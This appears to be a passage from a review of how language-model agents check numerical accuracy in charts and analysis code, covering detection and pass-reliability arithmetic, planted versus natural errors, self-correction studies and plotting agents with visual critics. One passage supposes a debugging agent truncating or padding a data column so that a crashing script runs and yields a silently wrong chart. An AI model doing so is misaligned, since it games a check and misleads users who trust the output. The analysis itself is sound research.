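# Self-checking of numerical accuracy in charts and code by language-model agents

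## Numerical fidelity and how a self-check is scored

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run code and act on the results. Companies and researchers now use such agents for much of their routine analysis, such as loading a dataset, computing figures and drawing a chart. Many agents then perform a self-check, which is any examination of their own output before delivering it, from a quick second reading to redoing the whole calculation. A self-check may catch crashes and untidy layout but miss wrong numbers, so it makes sense to measure how well it detects numerical errors separately from how well it detects other faults.

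Numerical fidelity means that every value shown or computed matches its source, or the correct derivation from that source, in amount, unit, entity and period. For example, this table gives the output of a company's two plants in thousands of tonnes.

| Plant | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 52 |
| South | 35 | 47 |

An agent has to draw the four values as grouped bars, with one colour per plant. It could fail in three ways. In the first, the script looks up a column named "Output" that isn't in the file, and Python stops with an error before producing an image. In the second, all four bars have the right height, but the chart has no legend, so readers can't tell which colour stands for North. In the third, the legend, title and axes are correct, but the bar for South in 2025 reaches 74 instead of 47. The third chart looks the best but does the most harm, because readers will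 conclude that South overtook North in 2025, when South trailed by five thousand tonnes in both years.

The crash is an execution failure, and a program can detect it without knowing anything about the plants, because the script returned an error and the image file is missing. In software testing, a test oracle is any procedure that separates correct behaviour from incorrect. Crash detection is a typical implicit oracle, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines as one that needs neither domain knowledge nor a specification and applies to nearly all programs.

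The missing legend is a structural error, meaning a fault in the form of an output, like a wrong chart type or a malformed file. A program can often detect this kind of error, too, without having the right answer. It can inspect the figure in memory, count two colours of bar, find no legend and raise a warning. The rule has exceptions, since a chart with the plant names written on the bars needs no legend, but applying it doesn't require knowing whether South produced 47 or 74.

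There is no such sign that the bar is wrong. A plant could well produce 74 thousand tonnes, the script ran to the end, and every part of the chart is in place. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong result from code that runs without any sign of failure. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fail Loudly* that successful execution does not establish that an analysis answers the intended question. Plausibility rules will catch some silent errors, such as a negative tonnage or a share above 100%, but to catch this one, a checker has to compare the bar with the table.

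Benchmarks for chart-drawing models make similar distinctions. *IChart2Code* (2026) separately grades whether a chart's code runs, whether its data are faithful and whether it looks right. *RealChart2Code* (2026) sorts faults into execution errors, layout and structural failures, and data mapping errors, with a further class for ignored instructions.

Some flaws, however, are hard to classify as either structural or numerical. In *VisAudit*, Liu, Kahirov and colleagues (2026) plant ten kinds of flaw in charts to see whether agents can find and fix them. Missing legends and altered values are easy to classify, but swapped legend labels are harder. When the labels are swapped, every bar has the right height and nothing is missing, yet a reader takes South's 47 for North's. This is a numerical error on the definition above, because the value is attached to the wrong entity. The same goes for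 a bar over the wrong year, or an axis labelled "tonnes" instead of "thousands of tonnes".

Derived values can go wrong in more ways. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, give the example of a business analyst who wants to find the region where active customers brought in the most revenue on average last quarter, not counting trial accounts. An agent can compute total revenue instead of the average, include the trial accounts, or use the calendar quarter when the company means the fiscal one. Each of these queries runs without error and returns a region, which is sometimes the right one by luck. Dutta and Moharir count such cases separately as correct answers with invalid computations. Numerical fidelity as defined here concerns only the value, so a lucky answer passes. This is a limitation because the same query may return the wrong region once somebody updates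 the database.

### How an agent draws and reviews a chart

The agent receives a request along with the data, either as text in the conversation or as a file it can open. The language model writes a script. A sandbox, an isolated computer environment, runs the script and returns its printed output, including any error messages. The plotting library saves the chart as an image file. The model sees that image only if the system passes it back and the model is a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Then the model revises the script or stops.

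OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* lets a model run Python, produce graphs, and crop or zoom into images. If the code fails, the model can keep rewriting and rerunning it until it succeeds. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* offers a similar sandbox for Python and Bash, a language for system commands.

Self-debugging means rewriting code in response to execution results, and what it fixes depends on how success is defined. If success means that the script ran, the loop repairs the crash in the example but leaves the wrong bar unchanged, because that script ran at the first attempt. The execution rate measures success in this sense, as the share of generated programs that run and produce an output. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports it only as an auxiliary figure beside its measures of the data, which is reasonable because the execution rate can be 100% even if every chart is wrong.

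### Four kinds of check

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides self-correction into an initial response, feedback on it, and refinement, and classifies methods by where the feedback comes from. For charts and analysis code, it helps to sort checks by what they examine, because a check can't find a discrepancy with something it doesn't examine.

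The check that takes the least effort is for the model to reread its script or answer with no new information. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, a term that goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Rereading can catch some numerical errors. If the four values are in the conversation and the model mistakenly typed 74 into the script, it can compare the script with those values. But if the script loaded the values from a file and the model saw only the first few rows, it lacks the data to make that comparison. And if the model misunderstood the question, it is likely to misunderstand it again. A different model can do the rereading instead, which Kamoi and colleagues class as cross-model correction. This may avoid repeating the misunderstanding, but it adds no data.

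Execution feedback, which consists of error messages, exit codes and printed output, shows whether code runs. It can show more if the code comes with tests. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* notes that the code executor becomes a perfect verifier when unit tests specify the intended behaviour. Chart requests rarely include such tests, so an agent must write its own and find the expected value. If it takes that value from its own answer, a test such as "South 2025 equals 74" will pass even if 74 is wrong, so the test checks no more than rereading the answer would.

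A check of the rendered image uses a visual critic, a model that examines the finished chart and sends corrections to the code-writing model. This works very well for the missing legend, overlapping labels and cut-off titles. To catch the wrong bar, the critic would have to read the bar's height off the axis and compare it with the table. The image alone is not enough because, as Tang and colleagues stress, a chart can look entirely plausible even when its numbers were extracted or derived incorrectly.

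The remaining checks compare the output with the source data or with an independent recomputation. The simplest extracts the plotted values from the figure and compares them with the table. Derived values have no table of right answers, because the script was written to produce them. Barr and colleagues describe the standard remedy, a pseudo-oracle, which is a second version of the program written independently, perhaps in another language. Both versions, f₁ and f₂, run on the same input x, and the oracle accepts only when f₁(x) = f₂(x). A weaker remedy is a metamorphic relation, a condition that must hold between several runs of one program. For an exponential function, the results for a and −a must multiply to 1. For the two plants, the script's totals for North alone and South alone must add up to its total for the company.

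The word "independently" matters here because if the same agent writes both scripts and takes "last quarter" to mean the calendar quarter in each, the two versions will agree on the wrong number. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank checks in eight tiers by this kind of independence in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research. Formal proof is at the top, followed by executable tests, with source citations lower down and the model's own judgment at the bottom. Their executable tests compare a result with ground truth, so a script that only finishes without an error does not earn that tier. They also stress that the ranking applies to checks, not systems. In the example, the same chart may have strong evidence that its code runs but only the model's opinion that South made 74.

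### The arithmetic of a pass

Scoring a self-check requires knowing whether each output was right and what the check concluded. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, combines the two in a grid. A wrong output is a detected error if the check flags it and a missed error if the check passes it. A right output is a false alarm if the check flags it and a correct pass if the check passes it. Checks that time out or stop without a verdict go in a separate column.

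Four rates follow.

- The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags as wrong, Pr(flag | wrong).
- The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the check flags as wrong, Pr(flag | right).
- Pass reliability is the share of passed outputs that are in fact right, Pr(right | pass).
- The repair rate is the share of detected errors that the agent then fixes, Pr(right at the end | wrong and flagged).

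People easily confuse detection rate with pass reliability. Computing a detection rate requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and a user doesn't know that. A user whose chart has passed the check wants to know whether to believe it, and that depends on pass reliability.

For example, a check might catch 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly flag 10% of right ones, which is close to what Luo and colleagues measured for coding agents. It could be applied to 100 charts from an agent that gets 30 wrong and to 100 from an agent that gets 70 wrong.

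| | 30 wrong in 100 | 70 wrong in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and flagged | 18 | 42 |
| Wrong but passed | 12 | 28 |
| Right but flagged | 7 | 3 |
| Right and passed | 63 | 27 |
| All that passed | 75 | 55 |
| Pass reliability | 84% | 49% |

The check is the same in both columns. A pass is decent evidence that a chart is correct in the left column, but in the right column a chart that passed is slightly more likely to be wrong than correct. Flags are more reliable in the right column, where 42 of 45 are justified (93%), compared with 18 of 25 in the left (72%).

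In general, let w be the share of outputs that are wrong before the check, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. If every check reaches a verdict,

pass reliability = (1 − w)(1 − a) / [(1 − w)(1 − a) + w(1 − d)].

A pass multiplies the odds that an output is right by (1 − a)/(1 − d), which here is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Starting odds of 70 to 30 become 5.25 to 1, or 84%, while starting odds of 30 to 70 become slightly less than even. For the weaker agent to reach 84%, the detection rate would have to rise from 60% to about 93%. Eliminating false alarms would raise its pass reliability only from 49% to 52%. When d equals a, the multiplier is 1 and a pass carries no information.

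A reported pass reliability therefore means little without the share of outputs that were correct to begin with. The 84% is only 14 points above the 70% that a check would score by passing every output.

The agent may also fail to repair errors it detects. Suppose it fixes half of them. In the left column it repairs 9 of the 18, so 30% of the originally wrong charts end up right, and the total number of right charts rises from 70 to 79. This assumes that the seven false alarms do no damage. If the agent introduces errors into all seven of those charts, the total rises only to 72.

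These figures can change considerably depending on what counts as a detection and whether accuracy is measured per value or per chart. Under the plain definition, a complaint about font size on the chart with the wrong bar counts as a detected error, although it would not help anyone find the 74. If each value in a 40-value chart independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole chart is right only about 67% of the time, so the same agent could be reported as 99% accurate per value or 67% accurate per chart.

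### Planted errors and natural ones

To measure a detection rate, a researcher needs wrong outputs, and can either create them deliberately or collect the agent's own errors.

One way to test self-checking is to plant a known error in a correct output. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), an experiment on how well people find mistakes in a model's reasoning, gives the usual reason for planting a single, deliberate error in a known place, which is that natural errors are hard to control. Liu and colleagues plant errors in charts by altering the plotting code, and leave the source table and a written summary intact as evidence. The agent always gets the chart, and may also get the table, the summary and the code, depending on the experiment. It makes edits, runs the code, looks at the new image and decides when to stop, without seeing the grader's verdict.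 The benchmark also contains error-free charts, without which an agent that always reported an error would look like an excellent reviewer.

Planting flaws is the better design for comparing legends with numbers, because the researcher can plant equally many of each and show every agent the same flaws. But it doesn't measure how often agents make each flaw, and the pass reliability it gives doesn't apply elsewhere. VisAudit has 1,900 flawed charts and 300 correct ones. The imaginary check from the table above would pass 760 of the flawed charts and 270 of the correct ones, a pass reliability of 26%. That figure would reflect the benchmark's mix of charts more than the quality of the check.

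Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. A bar altered from 47 to 74 contradicts the table next to it, but nothing in front of the agent contradicts a misreading of "last quarter". *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tests checks on database queries with both planted and real errors, warns that planting overstates real-world detection and recommends reporting results for the two side by side. For some tasks, it is possible to test whether artificial errors resemble real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) takes multiplication problems that a model got wrong, cuts each solution off just before the first bad step, draws 10,000 artificial errors for that point and looks for the model's actual error among them. I know of no equally simple procedure for a misunderstood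 business question.

The most important problem with using planted errors to test self-checking is that the agent did not make them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) works around this by placing the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own answer, it had the knowledge and did not use it. When the model really made the error, it is hard to tell whether it was unable to correct it or simply failed to, since ignorance may have caused the error in the first place. The method's limitation is that the model never wrote the planted text, which is attributed to it only by the layout of the conversation.

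Waiting for natural errors avoids that problem. Luo and colleagues find the earliest point at which an agent had a complete solution, replay the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh environment, and run the task's official grader on the result. They then compare the grade with the result of the agent's own check. This gives the true share of wrong first solutions, and so a pass reliability that describes real use, at least on those tasks. The method requires a grader. It also relies on language models as judges to locate the first complete solution and classify the check's outcome, and any misjudgment there affects the rates.

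Natural errors also make agents harder to compare. Each agent checks its own mistakes, and an agent that makes few may be left with the difficult ones, so a difference in detection rates reflects both skill at checking and the difficulty of the errors. The way a researcher selects errors can also determine a result in advance. Tsui also tested natural errors, all of which models had made and left uncorrected. The score for correcting them in place was therefore zero by construction, and the experiment could measure only how many the models caught when the same mistakes came from someone else.

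## Correcting arithmetic: a model's own errors and the same errors from others

Arithmetic word problems are the simplest way to test whether a model can find its own wrong numbers. Each problem has one right answer, and its text contains everything needed to redo the calculation, so a hidden table or blurred image can't explain a missed error. Much of the research uses GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems that take several steps of arithmetic. Its test set has 1,319 problems.

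In the best-known early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, models solved a problem, reviewed their solution and answered again, and their accuracy fell. GPT-4 got 95.5% of 200 GSM8K problems right at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Over two reviews, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% and Llama 2 from 62.0% to 36.5%. Some earlier papers had reported gains, but in their experiments the correct answers were used to decide when a model should stop revising. With the same help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5%.

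These totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction, but *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calculates the possible ranges. GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 183 after one review. It started with only nine wrong answers, so it corrected between zero and nine of them and changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. The drop therefore proves that GPT-4 made some right answers wrong, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4's ability to fix wrong answers, because it could have corrected all nine and still lost accuracy.

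### The same error under two labels

Self-Correction Bench helps distinguish models that cannot correct an error from models that can but do not. It places the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the wrong answer is 3. In the internal condition, Tsui writes the wrong answer into the model's own turn and lets the model continue, but the model ends its turn without adding anything. In the external condition, the wrong answer is in the user's message, and the model replies that the answer is 2.

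The full benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that language models really made. Tsui then computes

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

For example, one version of Llama 3.1 8B answered the GSM8K items correctly 36.3% of the time in the internal condition and 55.6% in the external one, a blind spot of about 35%. The average blind spot across 14 open non-reasoning models (those not specially trained to write out long working before they answer) was 64.5%, meaning they recovered from their "own" errors roughly a third as often as from the user's.

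Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the planted error in the model's turn, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B went from 11.7% accuracy to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with the mode on. "Wait" contains no arithmetic, so it must have activated an ability to correct these errors that the model already had.

The blind spot seems to come from training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets that Tsui examined, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might mark a correction, while the medians in two large datasets written by reasoning models are 30 and 170. Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 97% on the GSM8K items before Tsui fine-tuned it on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, which produced the version above with a 35% blind spot. Over 98% of those examples were unrelated to mathematics,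 so the model probably learned a habit of correcting errors rather than new arithmetic. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure is not an estimate for agents that run on them.

The evidence for "Wait" is also incomplete. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the 89.3% figure doesn't measure how the word affects correct answers. A prompt that makes a model reconsider may also make it abandon a correct answer, as GPT-4 did when asked to review its work.

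Tsui's internal condition also differs from a normal self-check because nobody asks the model to review anything. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) included such a request in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They attribute much of models' failure to correct their own errors to the chat template, the format that joins a conversation into one text and labels each part as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. They planted a wrong intermediate claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's own reasoning, kept the tasks where the model carried on without correcting it, and then told the model to audit its reasoning. In the comparison conditions, they gave the same audit instruction but also repeated the claim verbatim as a user message, calculator output or an entry in the system's memory.

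The main measure was how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. In the arithmetic tasks, Llama 3.3 70B never did so when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, but did so 86.7% of the time when the claim also appeared as a memory entry. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate rose from 16.7% to 70.0%. At least one of the new labels significantly raised the rate in ten of the 12 combinations of model and task type, each with 30 tasks, and the best label added between 23 and 93 percentage points.

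Chen and colleagues tested whether the gain came simply from a second copy of the claim pointing the model to the error. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Putting the copy in a plain wrapper with no role label brought that model to 40.0%, so the label accounts for about 30 of the 53 points it gained. Even so, the researchers knew which claim was wrong. In practice, an agent would have to find the error before relabelling it, or relabel every intermediate value.

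The result is also more about flagging errors than about getting the number right. When Chen and colleagues scored only the final answers, the labels changed accuracy by at most 17 points, and none of the changes was significant, though a moderate effect is easy to miss with 30 tasks. The models often recomputed the right value without mentioning the wrong one, which is enough for numerical fidelity because that requires only a correct value.

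Another of their experiments, which bears more directly on wrong outputs, planted a false claim in arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly. When the claim appeared in the model's own reasoning, it ended up in the final answer about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when it appeared under an external label. The 3.3% rose to 70% when they added one sentence telling the model to treat its memory as true and not verify it.

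### Errors that models really made

In both studies, the models tested had not made the planted errors themselves, so the results show the effect of labeling an error as the model's own or someone else's. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the conversational role in which an error appears, not who made it. When the models had made the errors themselves and left them uncorrected, moving the errors into the user's message helped much less, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed some of the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge.

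Models probably find it harder to detect errors in work they actually wrote, even when it is relabelled as someone else's. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares models that check their own solutions with models that check each other's. Models often favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and self-verification brought little gain. Verification was often more useful when the checker came from another model family. If a model finds a flawed argument convincing enough to write, it may well find the same argument convincing in a user's message.

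Some experiments that plant errors in a model's own text have more encouraging results. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are not reasoning models, often recovered from errors inserted in their reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models fixed an inserted error in 27% of cases as they continued writing. The position of the error may explain the differences. A model halfway through a derivation may run into a contradiction caused by the error as it writes the remaining steps, but little prompts it to continue once it has finished an answer.

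Models do not reliably reject errors in work by others either. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems on its own, then solve them again with Mistral's worked solutions provided. Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but made 114 right ones wrong, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and made 10 right ones wrong, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. A complete worked solution seems to be more persuasive than the bare false claims that Chen and colleagues used, and whether it helps depends heavily on which model provides the solution and which receives it.

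### Finding an error and fixing it

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested detection and correction separately on models' natural errors. Three models produced 346 wrong solutions on GSM8K-Complex, a selection of 500 longer GSM8K problems.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at first | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
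| Detected | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Corrected without a hint | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Corrected with a location hint | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |

DeepSeek, the strongest model, corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. Li's explanation is that a strong model rarely miscalculates, so its remaining errors tend to be misreadings of the problem, which rechecking does not fix. This is plausible, since calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's total and 22% of DeepSeek's, although the models themselves classified the errors. But the paradox depends on DeepSeek's five corrections out of 30. Three more would have closed the gap with GPT-3.5, and DeepSeek's confidence interval (6% to 35%) contains GPT-3.5's (20% to 34%).

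The detection rates are also hard to interpret because Li measured them only on wrong solutions. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether GPT-3.5 was good at recognising errors or called most solutions wrong. Claude could correct more errors than it detected because detection and correction were separate requests. A model that works through a problem again can reach the right answer without having judged the first one wrong.

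Surprisingly, hints about where the error was lowered the correction rate by more than 11 points for GPT-3.5 and by 16 for Claude. Li writes that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight. More importantly, the hints came from the models' own attempts to locate the faulty step. A wrong hint can lead a model to rework a correct step, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of accurate hints. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could not find an error themselves but could repair it when given its location.

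Although the study is recent, it used GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 2023, and Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024. Both are several generations behind the models in current agents.

Results from CorrectBench are more favourable. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared established revision methods on about 100 problems from each of several datasets, three of them mathematical. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over several models for methods that use no outside tools.

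| | GSM8K | AQUA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, no revision | 86.5 | 61.2 | 75.1 |
| Self-Refine (critique, then rewrite) | 91.7 | 69.5 | 81.8 |
| Chain-of-Verification (write and answer checking questions) | 92.2 | 71.1 | 79.3 |
| Reflexion without tools (reflect, then retry) | 67.6 | 48.3 | 65.0 |
| Step-by-step prompt, no revision | 92.0 | 60.2 | 72.6 |

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification improved accuracy on all three datasets by 4 to 10 points. Reflexion lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points, which Tie and colleagues suggest may be because it was designed to work with external tools. Self-correction methods evidently differ too much to be judged together. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning did as well as the best revision method, so the gain there may come from writing out more steps rather than from finding errors. That explanation doesn't hold for AQUA and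 MATH, where step-by-step prompting did slightly worse than the standard prompt. Reasoning models gained little from any extra revision.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found the largest gains where answers are easy to check. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to solve but easy to verify by substitution. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on this task without changing any right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice reasoning problems, the same model changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Comparing a bar with a number in a table is more like the formula task, while deciding what "last quarter" means is more like the multiple-choice problems.

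### When another round of revision helps

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on how often it corrects wrong answers, how often it spoils right ones and how many of each there are. Let A be the accuracy before revision, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and s the share of right answers that it spoils. After one round, the accuracy is

A′ = A(1 − s) + (1 − A)c.

Subtracting A leaves a change of (1 − A)c − As. This is positive when (1 − A)c > As, which for s above zero means

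c / s > A / (1 − A).

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use this inequality as a rule for when to continue revising. The right-hand side is 1.5 at 60% accuracy (0.60/0.40) and 19 at 95% accuracy (0.95/0.05).

Suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones. On 1,000 problems at 60% accuracy, it corrects 120 of the 400 wrong answers and spoils 12 of the 600 right ones, so accuracy rises to 70.8%. At 95% accuracy, it corrects 15 of the 50 wrong answers and spoils 19 of the 950 right ones, so accuracy falls to 94.6%. Reitich points out that at 95%, if the model spoils more than one right answer in 19, accuracy falls even if it corrects every wrong answer.

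The rule also applies to the check from the previous section, which caught 60% of errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct outputs. These rates are close to those of coding agents. If the agent repairs half of the errors it catches and damages the output after every false alarm, c is 30% and s is 10%. With a ratio of 3, revision raises accuracy only if it starts below 75%. The same limit applies to plotting agents that rework good charts.

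Measured cases fall on both sides of the line. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted changed answers for 29 open models and found that revision lowered GSM8K accuracy in 10 of 28 settings. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, which sounds reckless. But it started at only 17.4% accuracy, where any ratio above 0.21 is enough, and it gained 25.5 points. With so low a start, the second pass may partly have given the model room for working that it had skipped the first time. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220 right answers and 99 wrong ones, corrected 27 and spoiled 31. Its ratio was about 10.7, far better than Llama's, but it needed 12.3. (A cap on reasoning length had cut off about half of its first attempts, so the model might do better without one.)

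The same rule applies when the revision is repeated. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the accuracy that repeated revision approaches if the two rates stay constant, which is c/(c + s) in the notation above. For rates of 30% and 2%, that is 93.75%. Over many rounds, the model that starts at 60% rises towards this level and the model that starts at 95% falls towards it. Real rates probably won't stay constant, because the model is likely to correct the easy errors first.

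Accurate models need to leave their right answers alone when they revise. Liu and Meng tested seven models on three datasets and found that revision lowered accuracy unless the model changed fewer than about 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini broke even, while GPT-5 lost accuracy. They also tried a prompt that made GPT-4o-mini verify its answer before changing it. The share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2, though nearly all the wrong answers stayed wrong.

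## Plotting agents that debug their code and criticise their figures

An agent that draws charts has more to check its work against than a model that rereads its own arithmetic. If the script crashes, Python returns an error message, and if it runs, the agent can inspect the image. Many plotting agents use both kinds of feedback, an approach Yang, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *MatPlotAgent* (2024).

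MatPlotAgent starts with query expansion, in which a language model turns the user's request into detailed instructions about libraries, functions, parameters and data preparation. A code-writing model then writes a script. If the script crashes, the model tries again using the script and the error message, up to three times. Once the script produces an image, a visual critic compares it with the request and suggests changes, and the code-writing model revises the script.

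The table applies these steps to the chart of the two plants, in which South's bar for 2025 reaches 74 instead of 47.

| Step | What the model receives | Can it reveal the wrong bar? |
|---|---|---|
| Query expansion | The request | No, there is no chart yet |
| Self-debugging | The script and the error message | No, the script did not crash |
| Visual critic | The request, the script and the image | Only if the request or the script contains the right value |

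The last row follows from the critic's prompt, which *When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts* (Yang, 2026) prints in full. The critic receives the request, the script and the image, but not the data file. It can therefore check the bars against values typed into the request but not against values in a file, even though the original critic's guidelines include checking that the figure matches the data.

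Yang and colleagues tested their design on MatPlotBench, 100 plotting tasks that they built from two public chart galleries. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, rated each chart from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled a reference figure. GPT-4 scored 48.9 when it wrote the script in one attempt, 53.4 with query expansion and debugging, and 61.2 with the visual critic as well. GPT-3.5 scored 38.0, 41.6 and 47.5 under the same three conditions. The critic accounted for more than half of the gain with both models.

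It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from more accurate numbers. In one published example, the critic mainly fixed jumbled text. GPT-4V's scores correlated well with human ratings (0.88 for GPT-4's charts and 0.84 for GPT-3.5's), but a judge can achieve that by agreeing with people about which charts are blank or garbled, while still overlooking a single wrong bar.

### Debugging until the chart renders

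Self-debugging gets many failed charts to render. In *VisCoder2*, Ni, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained open models to write visualisation code and tested them on 888 tasks in eight languages, from Python to LilyPond, a language for sheet music. When a script failed, the model received the instruction, its previous code and an excerpt from the execution log, and had up to three more attempts. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, raised its execution rate from 73.1% to 82.4%. GPT-4.1 rose from 63.4% to the same 82.4%.

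Most of the gain came in the first round. The table gives the execution rates (in per cent) on the 196 Python tasks.

| | First attempt | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisCoder2-32B | 65.3 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.3 | 75.0 | 81.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.5 | 70.9 | 78.1 | 79.1 |

For VisCoder2, the three rounds of debugging added 10.7, 4.1 and 1.5 points. Ni and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the content of execution logs. The logs usually point to missing syntax, wrong parameters and bad references, which models fix quickly. They give little information about deeper semantic errors, such as confusing the meaning of two variables or relating the data incorrectly. In LaTeX, for example, debugging reduced VisCoder2's runtime and environment errors from 27 to 6, but its undefined-variable errors only from 28 to 23.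 The loop can at least detect undefined variables because they stop the code, but it never returns to a chart that renders with a wrong value.

Charts that needed debugging also scored worse than charts that ran at once. VisCoder2-32B's code ran at the first attempt on about 128 of the 196 Python tasks, and debugging fixed about 32 more. An AI judge scored how well each chart followed its instruction. With debugging, the share of all tasks that scored at least 75 out of 100 rose from 54% to 62%, or from about 106 tasks to about 122. So roughly 83% of the charts that ran at once reached 75, compared with about half of the fixed ones. The fixed charts probably came from harder tasks, so debugging may not have caused the difference, but a user still has more reason to doubt a chart whose code crashed at first.

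Ford and Rios (2025), in *Does It Run and Is That Enough?*, examined what remains wrong once charts run. They had GPT-4o-mini write a script from a description of a chart and its data, then repair any crash in up to three rounds. With two worked examples in the prompt, execution errors fell from 9.4% to 4.6% on ChartX, a benchmark with 1,152 test charts. On the Text2Chart31 benchmark, they fell from 14.1% to 4.5%, about half the rate of the best fine-tuned model in the comparison. Many crashes had trivial causes, such as a missing library or an argument the plotting function did not accept.

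Ford and Rios then inspected 100 randomly chosen charts by hand and judged 83 fully successful. Another 11 had the wrong style, such as a line chart instead of a bar chart, and 6 fell into a class that includes wrong data, misaligned axes and malformed output. The abstract calls these six hallucinations, but fewer than six may have had wrong values. Because the sample is small, the true share of charts in this class could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Still, after debugging, these faults were probably about as common as crashes, and a user is much less likely to notice them.

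Debugging might even create silent errors. The third most common error message in the first round on ChartX, with 18 cases, was that all arrays must be of the same length. Python raises this error when the columns of a table contain different numbers of values. A careful agent would find the missing value in the description, but the script would also run if the agent cut the longer column or padded the shorter one.

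Much of the measured advantage of the whole MatPlotAgent design also comes from producing an image more often. When Yang rebuilt the agent with GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer model, it averaged 71.6 on MatPlotBench, compared with 66.7 for single attempts. The agent produced an image for all 100 tasks, while the single attempts produced only 95. Among the images produced, the gap was 1.9 points instead of 4.9.

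### A critic that describes the figure first

MatPlotAgent's critic perceives the image, compares it with the request, diagnoses the faults and plans repairs in one free-form answer. Yang argues that such an answer can be too vague when a chart is badly wrong, and can ask for cosmetic changes when a chart is fine. Yang's structured critic instead writes two sections. It first describes what the figure shows and where it departs from the request, then turns these mismatches into specific code changes and states which parts to keep.

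Yang ran both critics on all 100 MatPlotBench tasks with three models. Each model criticised the figures produced by its own code. GPT-5.4 scored the final charts from 0 to 100 against a rubric.

| | Free-form critic | Structured critic | Gain (95% interval) | Charts better / tied / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.02 | 78.43 | +8.41 (5.28 to 11.58) | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.93 | 80.11 | +1.18 (−1.57 to 3.73) | 49 / 5 / 46 |
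| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.87 | 77.49 | +0.62 (−1.24 to 2.75) | 49 / 4 / 47 |

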